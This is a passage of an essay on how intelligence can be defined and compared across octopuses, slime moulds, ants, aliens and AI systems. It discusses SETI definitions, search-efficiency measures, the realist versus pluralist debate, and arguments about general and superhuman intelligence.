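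The goal-achievement definition can in principle apply to aliens whose science is very different from ours, because it depends only on results. Minsky's economy argument helps the modelling definition more. If he is right, any creature that solves a wide range of new problems with limited resources will have to represent objects, causes and goals, so the modelling definition wouldn't be limited to animals like us.

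### Intelligence as a radio transmitter

Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) can't give aliens problems to solve. They mostly look for radio signals and flashes of laser light, so they need a definition of intelligence they can apply with a telescope. *Seti with Ska*, which discusses what a very large radio telescope could look for, considers defining intelligence as "problem solving", which would include bacteria, or "tool making and using", which would include crows. It instead limits the term to civilisations whose radio waves we can distinguish from natural ones.

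Jill Tarter, an astronomer who spent her career on SETI, defines intelligence as "the ability to construct and operate large transmitters" in *Life, the Universe, and SETI in a Nutshell* (2004). She presents this as a practical definition and acknowledges that it reflects human biases. A terminology committee that included her later chose broader wording. For use only within SETI, *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) defines intelligence as the ability to deliberately engineer technology that astronomers might detect.

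By Tarter's definition, nobody on Earth was intelligent until about a century ago. *SETIBURST* (2017) puts our earliest radio transmissions about 100 light years away. An astronomer 200 light years from here with a perfect radio telescope would find the Earth silent today, because the waves now arriving there left in 1826. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but people have inherited two more centuries of discoveries, so the definition measures a society's accumulated technology at least as much as anybody's intelligence. It would also exclude a brilliant species that lived under water and couldn't light a fire to smelt metal.

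The word "deliberately" is also a problem. Without it, the committee's definition would include plants, which filled the Earth's atmosphere with oxygen that a distant astronomer could detect. But an astronomer can't tell through a telescope whether something was done deliberately, because that depends on the mind of whoever did it. Wright and colleagues admit that they aren't sure how to classify a beaver's dam or the tunnels under an anthill.

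These definitions work well enough as rules for searching. Like the Seagull Test, they are meant to make a positive result trustworthy, even if a negative result tells us little. In *Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Tarter calls the name SETI a misnomer because nobody knows how to detect intelligence directly across interstellar distances. Researchers can detect only technology and infer that somebody made it. When she wrote, forty years of searches had not been sensitive enough to pick up television broadcasts like ours from even the nearest stars, though some could have detected our most powerful radar from 1,500 light years away. The failure to find signals was therefore very weak evidence about who was there.

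Astronomers can also mistake a natural signal for the work of a mind, so they need to know what nature can produce without one. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell noticed extremely regular radio pulses, 1.3 seconds apart, and her group half-jokingly labelled the source LGM, for "little green men". It turned out to be a spinning star of a kind nobody had seen before.

SETI researchers can reply that they needn't allow for every possible alien. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) argues that any species able to build radio or laser transmitters will think enough like us for us to understand it, because building the equipment requires such thinking. That may be too hopeful, since alien technology might arise without theories, as Whiteson (2026) suggests in *Do aliens do physics?*. People made steel and beer for thousands of years before they understood the chemistry. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) also notes that the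 searches assume that aliens want to announce themselves and have technology like Earth's in the mid-twentieth century. A species that kept quiet would fail the test because it wasn't motivated, like Bitterman's fish when they weren't hungry.

### Profiles

In *Profiling nonhuman intelligence* (2014), the dolphin researcher Denise Herzing argues that biologists have mostly measured other species by their likeness to humans, and that they should describe types of intelligence before trying to rank them. Her scheme, which doesn't depend on transmitters, has five dimensions: brain size relative to body size, the complexity of the creature's signals, the complexity of individuals, the complexity of their social life, and how they interact with other species.

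Herzing applies the scheme to dolphins, octopuses, bees, microbes and machines. Each gets a profile instead of a total, so two can differ without either ranking higher. A dolphin has a large brain, a varied repertoire of sounds and many companions. An octopus has a large brain for an invertebrate but lives alone. Bees have tiny brains, but they dance to tell one another where the flowers are. Microbes have no brains, though many exchange chemical signals and live in close partnership with other species.

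The scheme avoids having to decide how much social life should count relative to brain size, but somebody still has to choose the dimensions. Relative brain size has no obvious meaning for a machine, and an alien without a brain would get the lowest possible score on it regardless of what the alien could do. Social life may help intelligence to evolve, but an individual doesn't become less intelligent by living alone. The profile is probably most useful for reminding biologists what to look at when they meet something unfamiliar. It can't establish that the five dimensions are parts of intelligence, or rule out a sixth that no creature on Earth has.

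### Eight arms

Octopuses are a good test of any general definition, because their ancestors separated from ours about 600 million years ago. Our last common ancestor was probably something like a small flat worm. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, reviews what biologists know about octopus intelligence and stresses that most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Each arm can taste and touch what it meets and control many of its own movements, and even a severed arm will pull away from a harmful touch.

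It is hard to say whether the agent is the whole octopus or a single arm. Biologists have wondered whether the brain can guide an arm in detail or only start it moving. In an experiment described by Hoffmann, an octopus had to send one arm through a transparent maze to reach food. The route took the arm out of the water, where it could no longer follow a chemical trail, so the octopus had to steer it by eye. Most of the animals succeeded. The brain can evidently guide an arm when it needs to, which is a good reason to treat the octopus as one agent. But when an arm explores a crevice by itself, it may be more useful to treat the arm as an agent.

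Where we draw the boundary of the agent affects its score. In Legg and Hutter's framework, everything outside the agent belongs to the environment. If the agent is the whole octopus, an arm's ability to find a crab by touch counts as part of the octopus's intelligence. If the agent is only the central brain, that ability belongs to the environment and makes it easier for the brain to get food.

An animal's goals are no easier to identify. Octopuses learn slowly in many laboratory tasks, but Hoffmann reports that some work out within minutes that they can put out a bright light by squirting water at it. In 1959 the psychologist Peter Dews described three octopuses that he trained to pull a lever for pieces of fish. Two learned to do it fairly steadily. The third, Charles, pulled so hard that the lever broke, dragged a lamp into the water and soaked the people who came to the tank. Charles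 performed poorly if his goal was to get fish but well if it was to get rid of the lamp and the visitors, and Dews's records of lever pulls couldn't show which goal he had.

Coelho Mollo judges behaviour by the goals that a system "plausibly possesses". To work out which goals an octopus plausibly has, biologists can draw on what they know about animals, for example that they look for food when hungry and hide when frightened. They would have much less to go on with a creature from another planet.

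### A maze without a brain

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow film that creeps over rotting logs, is a single cell with a huge number of nuclei and can grow to the size of a dinner plate. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a small plastic maze and then put food at two points. Over several hours, it withdrew from the dead ends and kept a thick tube joining the food, usually by the shortest route. When two routes were almost equal in length, it was about equally likely to keep either.

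The slime mould can do this without comparing routes. Fluid flows back and forth through its tubes. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid thicken and so carry more, while tubes with little flow wither. A short route resists the flow less, so its tubes tend to survive. Craik's trickle of water shapes its channel in a similar way. The slime mould has solved a problem under the goal-achievement definition, though perhaps only one kind. But it hasn't yet shown any intelligence under the modelling definition, because nothing in the process represents a route before the slime mould has grown along it.

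Another experiment is a harder case for the modelling definition. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds to three spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals. The slime moulds slowed down each time, and many slowed down again when a fourth spell was due, although the air stayed warm. Something inside them had kept time and affected what they did before the event. But internal rhythms that synchronise with the cold spells could produce this result without the slime mould having any idea of what was coming. A defender of the modelling definition would want to see the slime mould use its forecast to choose between actions.

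A slime mould's memory may be partly outside its body. It leaves a trail of slime as it moves, and it tends to avoid places where it finds one. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues put slime moulds behind a U-shaped barrier with sugar on the far side, and almost all of them got round it. When the researchers coated the dish with slime beforehand, so that the trail no longer showed where a slime mould had been, only about a third succeeded. Whether the slime mould remembers where it has been or follows a simple rule about slime depends on whether the trail counts as part of the agent or part of its environment.

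Slime moulds are also hard to count. If you cut one in half, you get two that can live separately, and if they touch again they can merge. With slime moulds, unlike rats, a biologist who wanted to compare the intelligence of individuals would first have to decide how many there were.

### Beating a random search

In 2025 Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin proposed a measure of intelligence for living systems of every kind, with or without neurons. They treat solving a problem as a search through possible states, and compare the cost of the system's search with the cost of a random one. The search efficiency is

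*K* = log₁₀(cost of random search / cost of the system's search).

A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means that its search is ten times cheaper. For instance, an amoeba might start at the closed end of a corridor 100 steps long, with food at the other end. A walker that steps forwards or backwards at random takes 10,000 steps on average to get there. The table compares it with others:

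| What moves along the corridor | Steps to the food | Random steps / actual steps | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random walker | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| An amoeba that wanders but drifts towards the smell | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| An amoeba that goes straight to the food | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| A ball, if the corridor slopes down | 100 | 100 | 2 |

Unlike Yudkowsky's optimisation power, search efficiency is higher for the monkey that could see the light switches than for the one in the dark, because the first monkey needed far fewer attempts.

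Chis-Ciure and Levin apply their measure to an amoeba that follows a chemical signal and to a flatworm that regrows its head. When researchers put certain flatworms in a barium solution, the worms' heads fall apart, but the worms later grow new heads that tolerate barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat this regrowth as a search for a pattern of gene activity that works. An animal has thousands of genes, so random trials would take an astronomical time, and the flatworm scores far higher than the amoeba.

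Much of that score reflects how badly the random search does. Cells don't switch genes on and off at random, because they inherit responses to many kinds of damage, and one of these may happen to help against barium. Minsky made a similar point about birds, which don't have to work out how to fly because the ability evolved over a trillion bird-years, by his estimate. If the search includes those years, a bird's first flight looks much less efficient.

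Even in the corridor, the amoeba's score depends on the baseline. It would score 0 against a blind walker that turned back only when it hit a wall, because that walker would also reach the food in 100 steps. In a corridor ten times as long, the original random walker would need a million steps and the amoeba 1,000, so the amoeba's score would rise from 2 to 3, although it followed the smell in the same way.

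The score also depends on what we count as the agent. Suppose an octopus looks for a crab by feeling in different crevices with all eight arms, each choosing its crevices at random. The octopus will find the crab about eight times as fast as it would with one arm. Compared with a random search by one arm, its search efficiency is log₁₀ 8, or about 0.9. If we count each arm as a separate agent, each one scores 0.

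### Is almost everything intelligent?

The ball in the table has the same score as the best amoeba, and many other things would also score well. A river, for example, reaches the sea far faster than a random walk would. Levin has long argued that cognition extends to single cells and even simpler systems, and this kind of result doesn't bother him much. Hochberg, who also counts physical systems, thinks that they can only react, and can't choose between paths or check for errors and correct them.

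A measure can be useful even if everything gets a score. Temperature is useful, although everything has one, including ice. Coelho Mollo wanted a threshold so that the word "intelligence" would still add something, but a defender of the measure could answer that the size of the score provides that information. That answer requires the scores to rank things sensibly, and here the ball gets the same score as the amoeba.

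A better test would put an obstacle in the way. The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, as long as nothing comes between them. If a card blocks the filings, they press against it and stay there, whereas Romeo climbs the wall that keeps him from Juliet. James considered the ability to reach the same end by different means a mark of mind. By this standard, the slime mould that got round the U-shaped barrier did better than a ball, which would have stayed inside it.

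Getting past one obstacle isn't enough to show intelligence, because water would also get past the U-shaped barrier by filling it until it spilled over the ends. But a slime mould might still reach the food if it were uphill, and water would not. As the obstacles become more varied, fewer things will keep reaching the same end, and water is among the first to fail. The definition therefore has to require a wide range of environments again, which brings back the problem of choosing them. This requirement is also a reasonable way to exclude the ball without requiring neurons, which an alien might not have.

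### What an observer has to know first

Suppose a probe finds a brown mat on the sea floor of an ice-covered moon. Over twenty years the mat changes shape, and more of it ends up near warm vents. The mat might be intelligent, or it might just grow faster where it is warm, as mould does.

To apply the goal-achievement definition, the researchers need to know what the agent is. It could be the mat, each strand, or a swarm of smaller creatures that built the mat as corals build a reef. They also need some idea of its goals. "Reaching warmth" and "getting away from the cold current" both fit what they have seen, but if a vent opened in the current, the agent's score would depend on which goal they chose. They need to know what it can sense and do, because failing to reach a vent means little if there is a crack in the way that it can't cross. And they need to know what would happen if it were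 only drifting and growing at random.

A definition of intelligence that requires speed could exclude alien minds that think slowly. Minsky says that speed distinguishes intelligence, and he dismisses the coral reef partly because corals build so slowly. But in very cold surroundings, chemical reactions can run millions of times slower than in our bodies. A mind made of such reactions might consider a question for a thousand years, so twenty years of observation would be too short to judge its intelligence.

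The researchers can learn some of this as they go. They can guess a goal from part of the evidence and see whether the guess predicts the rest, as with Yudkowsky's monkey. If they cover one vent and the mat moves to another by a route it has never used, "reaching warmth" becomes a better guess. If they separate the strands and the strands keep moving in a coordinated way, the agent is more likely to be a population of strands that signal to one another than a single mat. But the researchers' first guesses will still come from life on Earth, the only kind they know.

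To apply the modelling definition, the researchers would need all of this evidence and would also have to change the value of an outcome before the mat could learn from the consequences, much as Adams and Dickinson did with rats. They might find that vents tremble for a year before they go cold. If the mat had never been at a vent that died, but began to leave a trembling vent that was still warm, simple learning from rewards would be a poor explanation. The mat might still have inherited a response to trembling, so the researchers would have to try a warning that its ancestors could never have met. If the mat then stayed where it was, they would need to know whether it could detect the warning.

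## Is intelligence one thing, many things or a label?

Suppose the researchers learn what the mat can detect and what it is trying to reach. They could then predict its movements years ahead and still disagree about whether it is more intelligent than a slime mould. One researcher might think the question has an answer that better tests would reveal. Another might think the mat and the slime mould are good at different things, and that there is nothing more to find out. A third might suspect that the question is mostly about what impresses researchers.

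Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the first two positions realism and pluralism. They define realism as the view that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that scientists can discover this process, and that scientists can rank systems by how closely each approximates it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They think there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that comparing the intelligence of different systems is therefore impossible or meaningless.

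Realists think that a dolphin, a person and a program are all imperfect solutions to one abstract problem, even if they go through different steps. That problem might be getting as much of what you want as limited computing power allows. Hutter's AIXI is the clearest example of this view because it defines the best behaviour for every computable environment at once.

Many researchers fall in between. A researcher may believe intelligence is a single process but test abilities separately because nobody has a good universal test. Oldenburg and colleagues infer people's views largely from their methods. For example, a team that adds up a model's scores in law, medicine and mathematics treats these abilities as parts of one thing, whatever the team believes.

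Realists and pluralists also interpret the same results differently. When larger language models do better at many tasks, realists see progress towards a general ability, while pluralists see developers getting better at the tests they chose. When a model fails, realists expect more training or a better design to fix the problem, while pluralists suspect a deep mismatch with human minds. Such suspicions can go out of date quickly. For example, AI models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to solving it in less than a year. But this doesn't refute pluralism, since developers might fix each failure in a separate way.

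### The ant's way home

A desert ant may wander more than a hundred metres from its nest, turning many times, and then run home in a nearly straight line. It uses light from the sky as a compass and keeps track of how far it has gone in each direction. Biologists call this path integration. If the ant has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west.

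Pluralists cite the ant as evidence that no method is best everywhere. Path integration suits a flat desert with few landmarks, but an ant that relied on it in a forest would keep running into obstacles. Realists reply that ants and humans use different methods to solve the same problem of planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that this problem exists only in the mind of the person analysing the ant. The ant does what worked for its ancestors, and calling that "path planning" attributes a human goal to it. The pluralist in Oldenburg and colleagues' paper also says that ants just follow chemical gradients. This claim doesn't fit the paper's own account of path integration, but the pluralist argument doesn't depend on the claim.

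A 2006 experiment by Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues helps to settle part of this dispute. They let ants walk ten metres along a channel to food, then glued pig-bristle stilts to the legs of some ants and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts went about five metres too far, and the ants with shortened legs stopped about four metres too soon. The ants seem to have measured distance by something like counting steps. A person who relied on her outbound step count to return from a mountain hut in fog would also go too far if she took longer steps on the way back.

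Someone who knew only that ants add up steps and directions could have predicted these mistakes. The description of the problem correctly predicts how both ants and people go wrong, so it is more than something humans read into the ant's behaviour. People can even do a version of the ant's task without counting. People led blindfolded along two sides of a triangle can walk roughly back to where they started.

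Realists are therefore right that an ant and a person can face the same problem, at least when someone describes it this narrowly. But that isn't enough to put both on one scale. Ants are very good at path integration, and people with maps are better at crossing cities. To combine these abilities into a single ranking, a realist has to say how much each one counts, and the ranking can depend heavily on those weights, as it does with universal intelligence.

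Realists sometimes point out that physics has universal laws, although the things it describes vary enormously. Pluralists reply that this comparison assumes that intelligence also has universal building blocks, which is what the two sides disagree about. Even if intelligence does have them, a universal theory needn't provide a ranking. Aerodynamics explains how gulls, bats and helicopters fly, but not which of them is the best flyer. Oldenburg and colleagues' version of realism allows different systems to be optimal under different limits on resources. A realist who accepts this may still believe in a single process, but can't expect it to rank every pair of minds.

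### When every survivor is intelligent

Pluralism has the opposite difficulty. If intelligence is whatever lets a creature succeed in its own environment, every living species has it, including grass. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the word would then be useless for telling things apart. They suggest instead studying properties such as how dangerous an agent is to other agents, how efficient it is given its body and surroundings, and how inventive it is compared with others.

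Pluralists who adopt this suggestion still have to compare agents. Anyone who calls a crow more inventive than a pigeon needs a standard of invention that applies to both. Oldenburg and colleagues say that such standards are valid only for a particular set of species. That is reasonable, but the same limit applies to a ranking of apes above lemurs on a set of laboratory tasks.

Strict pluralism also rules out uncontroversial comparisons. It holds that a fair comparison must account for the exact agent in its exact environment, which, as Oldenburg and colleagues note, would mean comparing each agent only with itself. Two ants from neighbouring nests have slightly different bodies and surroundings. If those differences prevent a comparison, we can't say that one ant navigates better than the other, even if one gets home and the other dies in the sun. If they don't, the pluralist has to explain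 how much greater the differences must be, as between an ant and an octopus, before comparison stops making sense. It is more plausible that comparisons gradually become less informative as agents share fewer problems.

### The observer's state of mind

Alan Turing ended his 1948 report on intelligent machines for Britain's National Physical Laboratory with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. We aren't tempted to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict what it does, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a machine is intelligent because one of them has worked out its rules.

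Turing described a small experiment to go with this idea. Someone plays chess against a poor human player and against a "paper machine", a person who chooses each move by following written rules, as a computer would. Turing said that the player might find it hard to tell the two opponents apart, and that he had done a version of the experiment himself. His 1950 test replaced chess with conversation on almost any subject.

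Some philosophers think Turing was warning against prejudice, while others think he regarded intelligence as something like colour. A tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. Redness therefore depends on observers but not on anyone's opinion, because someone who sees the tomato under a yellow street lamp can be wrong about its colour. Similarly, a machine would be intelligent if it seemed intelligent to an average questioner under fair conditions, such as when the questioner can't see which player is the machine. This interpretation fits well with Turing's view that it would be absurd to settle by opinion poll whether machines can think.

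In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam see intelligence as a label that people attach to a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive, such as planning, communicating and making tools. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but visible only from the right place, and whose colours depend on having eyes like ours. Noticing these traits in one another helped our ancestors because they could then copy anyone who had found a way to escape leopards. Desmond and Haslam think that we notice intelligence when somebody surprises us with what they achieve.

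Surprise explains some of our odder judgements. Some ground squirrels disguise their smell by chewing shed rattlesnake skin and rubbing it on their fur, which seems clever to us. A squirrel that freezes in front of a car seems stupid, although keeping still protects it from its natural predators. *Portia* spiders were planning detours long before any biologist noticed, so the discovery changed only our expectations. People also tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once computers can do it reliably, as happened with chess.

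If intelligence is only a label, it is less clear why our judgements of it predict anything. Desmond and Haslam have a good answer for humans. Someone who speaks in complex sentences can almost certainly also plan dinner, because the two abilities develop together in children. The same inference misleads us about other species. A sea otter that uses tools may not be able to count or recognise itself in a mirror. But their answer relies on certain abilities usually occurring together in people, which is a fact that doesn't depend on who is watching.

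Desmond and Haslam also warn that surprise produces false positives. In 1904, a horse called Clever Hans amazed crowds in Berlin by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans stopped tapping when he saw small, unconscious movements by the questioner, and that he usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. If intelligence were no more than the observer's response, the crowds could not have been wrong about Hans. Someone who thinks that intelligence is like colour can say that the crowds judged Hans under poor conditions, like people judging a colour in bad light. But Pfungst's conditions were better only because they revealed what the horse could do without help, so the horse's abilities determined whether the crowds were right.

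Surprise isn't necessary for judging something intelligent either. Nobody is surprised when a world chess champion beats a beginner, and nobody thinks the champion is less intelligent because the win was expected. We can predict that she will win without knowing which moves she will play. The observer view explains well why people notice intelligence in some places and overlook it in others, but it doesn't explain why the champion keeps winning.

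### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange that followed. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which he said humans play badly because we don't have enough memory to search many lines of play. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he objected to the term "artificial general intelligence" on similar grounds.

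Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

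LeCun answered in February 2026 in a longer paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors deny that they have confused the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, real brains have too little time and memory to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better.

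Humans can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and a rule determines whether a lamp is on for each setting of the panel. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰, and most of the possible rules have no description much shorter than a list of the lamp's state for every setting. No person could learn such a rule, but all the computers in the world couldn't store one either, so this limit doesn't show that humans are specialised compared with anything else.

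Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a similar weakness. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from 1985 could run any program a modern computer can run. In this sense it is as general as a brain, so the argument can't explain what is special about brains. His point about chess and aeroplanes is stronger. Humans have learned to do many things that natural selection never prepared them for, and no other animal has come close. This is good evidence that human intelligence is much more general than a chimpanzee's, and is compatible with LeCun's claim that humans can do very little of what is possible.

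LeCun doesn't fit neatly into either of Oldenburg and colleagues' camps. He denies that any mind is general, but he gives a single account of intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. This is close to the modelling definition and could apply to a specialist as well as a generalist.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence as the goal of AI research with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do, and to learn useful things that we can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important. They also argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. That holds only if the tasks have nothing in common,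 since a child who learns to add can do many different sums without spending energy on learning each one.

People who disagree about whether human intelligence is general can still agree about how a particular machine compares with humans. According to Fortune (2026), both men said at Davos in January 2026 that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said that AI systems were then "nowhere near" it. Models have improved a great deal since.

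### What "smarter than humans" could mean

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because there is no single scale of intelligence. He names eight animals, including a squirrel, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, and says there is no scientific evidence that they can be ranked by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but it is worse than us at many other things. Kelly thinks that minds differ along many dimensions and that every design involves trade-offs, so AI may be very different from us, and better at many things, without ranking above us.

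A comment on the essay in The New Atlantis applies the same reasoning to dogs, crows and chimpanzees. Dogs are better than chimpanzees at reading human voices and gestures, and crows are much better than dogs at using tools, so it isn't really meaningful to ask which of the three is most intelligent. The comment accepts that IQ tests have predictive power among people.

Kelly's animals are good evidence against a complete ranking, but "smarter than humans" requires only that one kind of mind rank above another. The first example in his own list of minds that we might regard as superior to us in some way is "a mind like a human mind, just faster in answering". Such a mind could answer every question that a person can, and sooner. It would be at least as good as a human mind on every dimension of intelligence, so it would rank higher however many dimensions there are.

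The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made much the same point in a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, he says, a basketball strategy that is intelligent if you want to win is stupid if you want to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and he expects "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence.

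Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but gave an example he thought almost anyone would accept. He imagined a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed. If it started with what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added sped-up copies of other great scientists and writers, all able to work together. Whatever we called them, they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life.

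Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". In the 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity, and a faster Einstein would only have reached the same conclusion sooner. Pinker also argued that speed is of limited use in science because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit doubles the number of theories, someone who searches a thousand times faster can examine theories only about ten bits longer in the same time. Scientists would also still have to wait for experimental results.

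Aaronson answered the argument about exponential growth by saying that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, with greater speed added to it. The argument would be good if Einstein had tried out theories one after another. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, because a fast Einstein would have an enormous advantage where progress depends on thinking, but a much smaller one where it depends on waiting for a clinical trial to finish.

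Pinker and Aaronson continued the debate a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker said he could recognise a superintelligence if he saw one, just as he could recognise Superman. But he argued that Superman's flight, strength and X-ray vision come from a comic-book writer's imagination, and that no single phenomenon called "superpower" explains them. Machines that fly and machines that see X-rays use different technologies. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a single device that makes calls, plays music, stores books and does calculations. He restated his question without the word "intelligence", asking what will happen when machines can do everything important that we can do, but much better.

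Pinker wondered in 2022 why anybody would want one system to do many jobs when engineers could build the best possible translator, car driver or protein-folding predictor. A single language model now translates, writes programs, drafts legal documents and proves theorems, while driving and protein-folding prediction still mostly rely on specialised systems. This shows that combining many abilities in one machine can be practical, but not that one ability lies behind everything a language model does.

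Aaronson's restatement answers the charge that claims about superintelligence are meaningless. "This system can find flaws in software faster than any human team" has a clear meaning for both realists and pluralists. A list of such abilities may also be all that matters in practice, since a logger can cut down a squirrel's tree even if the squirrel is better at remembering where acorns are.

But anyone who restates the claim this way can no longer assume that evidence of one ability is evidence of another. If intelligence is one capacity, evidence that a machine is superhuman at mathematics is also some evidence that it will be superhuman at persuading voters. A list of abilities requires separate evidence for each one, or evidence that they tend to improve together. Forecasts about superintelligence often depend on such links between abilities, and researchers can test them without deciding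 what intelligence is.

Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that realists worry mainly about superintelligence, while pluralists worry about particular harms from particular systems. Pinker fits this pattern, since the dangers he mentions include systems that replace workers, sort people unfairly or deceive them. But the connection is looser than this, because a pluralist can reasonably fear one machine that is good at hacking, planning and deception, even if those are three unrelated abilities.

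### A cluster, like health

None of this explains why a single word for all these abilities is useful in so many languages and sciences. Pinker compares *g* to the overall score in a pentathlon, although he does so to argue that we shouldn't extrapolate from IQ to machines. Good swimmers are also, on average, better fencers and shooters, so the total summarises something real about athletes, even though it doesn't explain how their bodies work.

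The philosopher Richard Boyd described biological species as clusters of properties. No single property is essential to every member, but the properties tend to occur together because something links them. Health and fitness can be understood in the same way. They include good circulation, sound joints and strong lungs, which affect one another. Someone with a bad knee, for example, exercises less, which is bad for her heart.

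We can often compare people's health without a formula. A man with flu is less healthy than he will be once he fully recovers, if nothing else goes wrong. There may be no answer to whether a man with asthma is healthier than a woman with a bad knee. But a doctor can answer narrower questions, such as which of them is more likely to finish a long walk or need an operation.

If intelligence is a cluster like this, it can support some comparisons without being a single capacity. The word is also more than a label, even without a complete ranking, because people who judge that someone is clever can use the cluster to predict what else she can do. The prediction is reliable only where the same causes keep the cluster together. For example, a resting heart rate of 40 is often a sign of athletic training in people, but a low heart rate isn't a sign of training in a giant tortoise, whose heart may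 beat fewer than ten times a minute.

Some links between human mental abilities probably don't extend to other kinds of minds. For example, digit span correlates with reasoning in children but not in computers. Other links may hold for any agent with limited resources. It is hard to plan well without predicting what actions will do, and hard to predict anything in an unfamiliar place without learning about it. Richens and colleagues made part of this precise by proving that an agent that achieves enough long-term goals must have information about how its world responds to its actions. So if an alien planned well in one new place after another, we could reasonably expect it to learn well too, but we would have no reason to expect it to recognise faces or enjoy riddles.

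Biologists can find out which abilities occur together only by testing many kinds of agent, and even abilities that seem related can occur separately. The cleaner wrasse, for example, did better than most chimpanzees on the two-plate task but seems to lack working memory.
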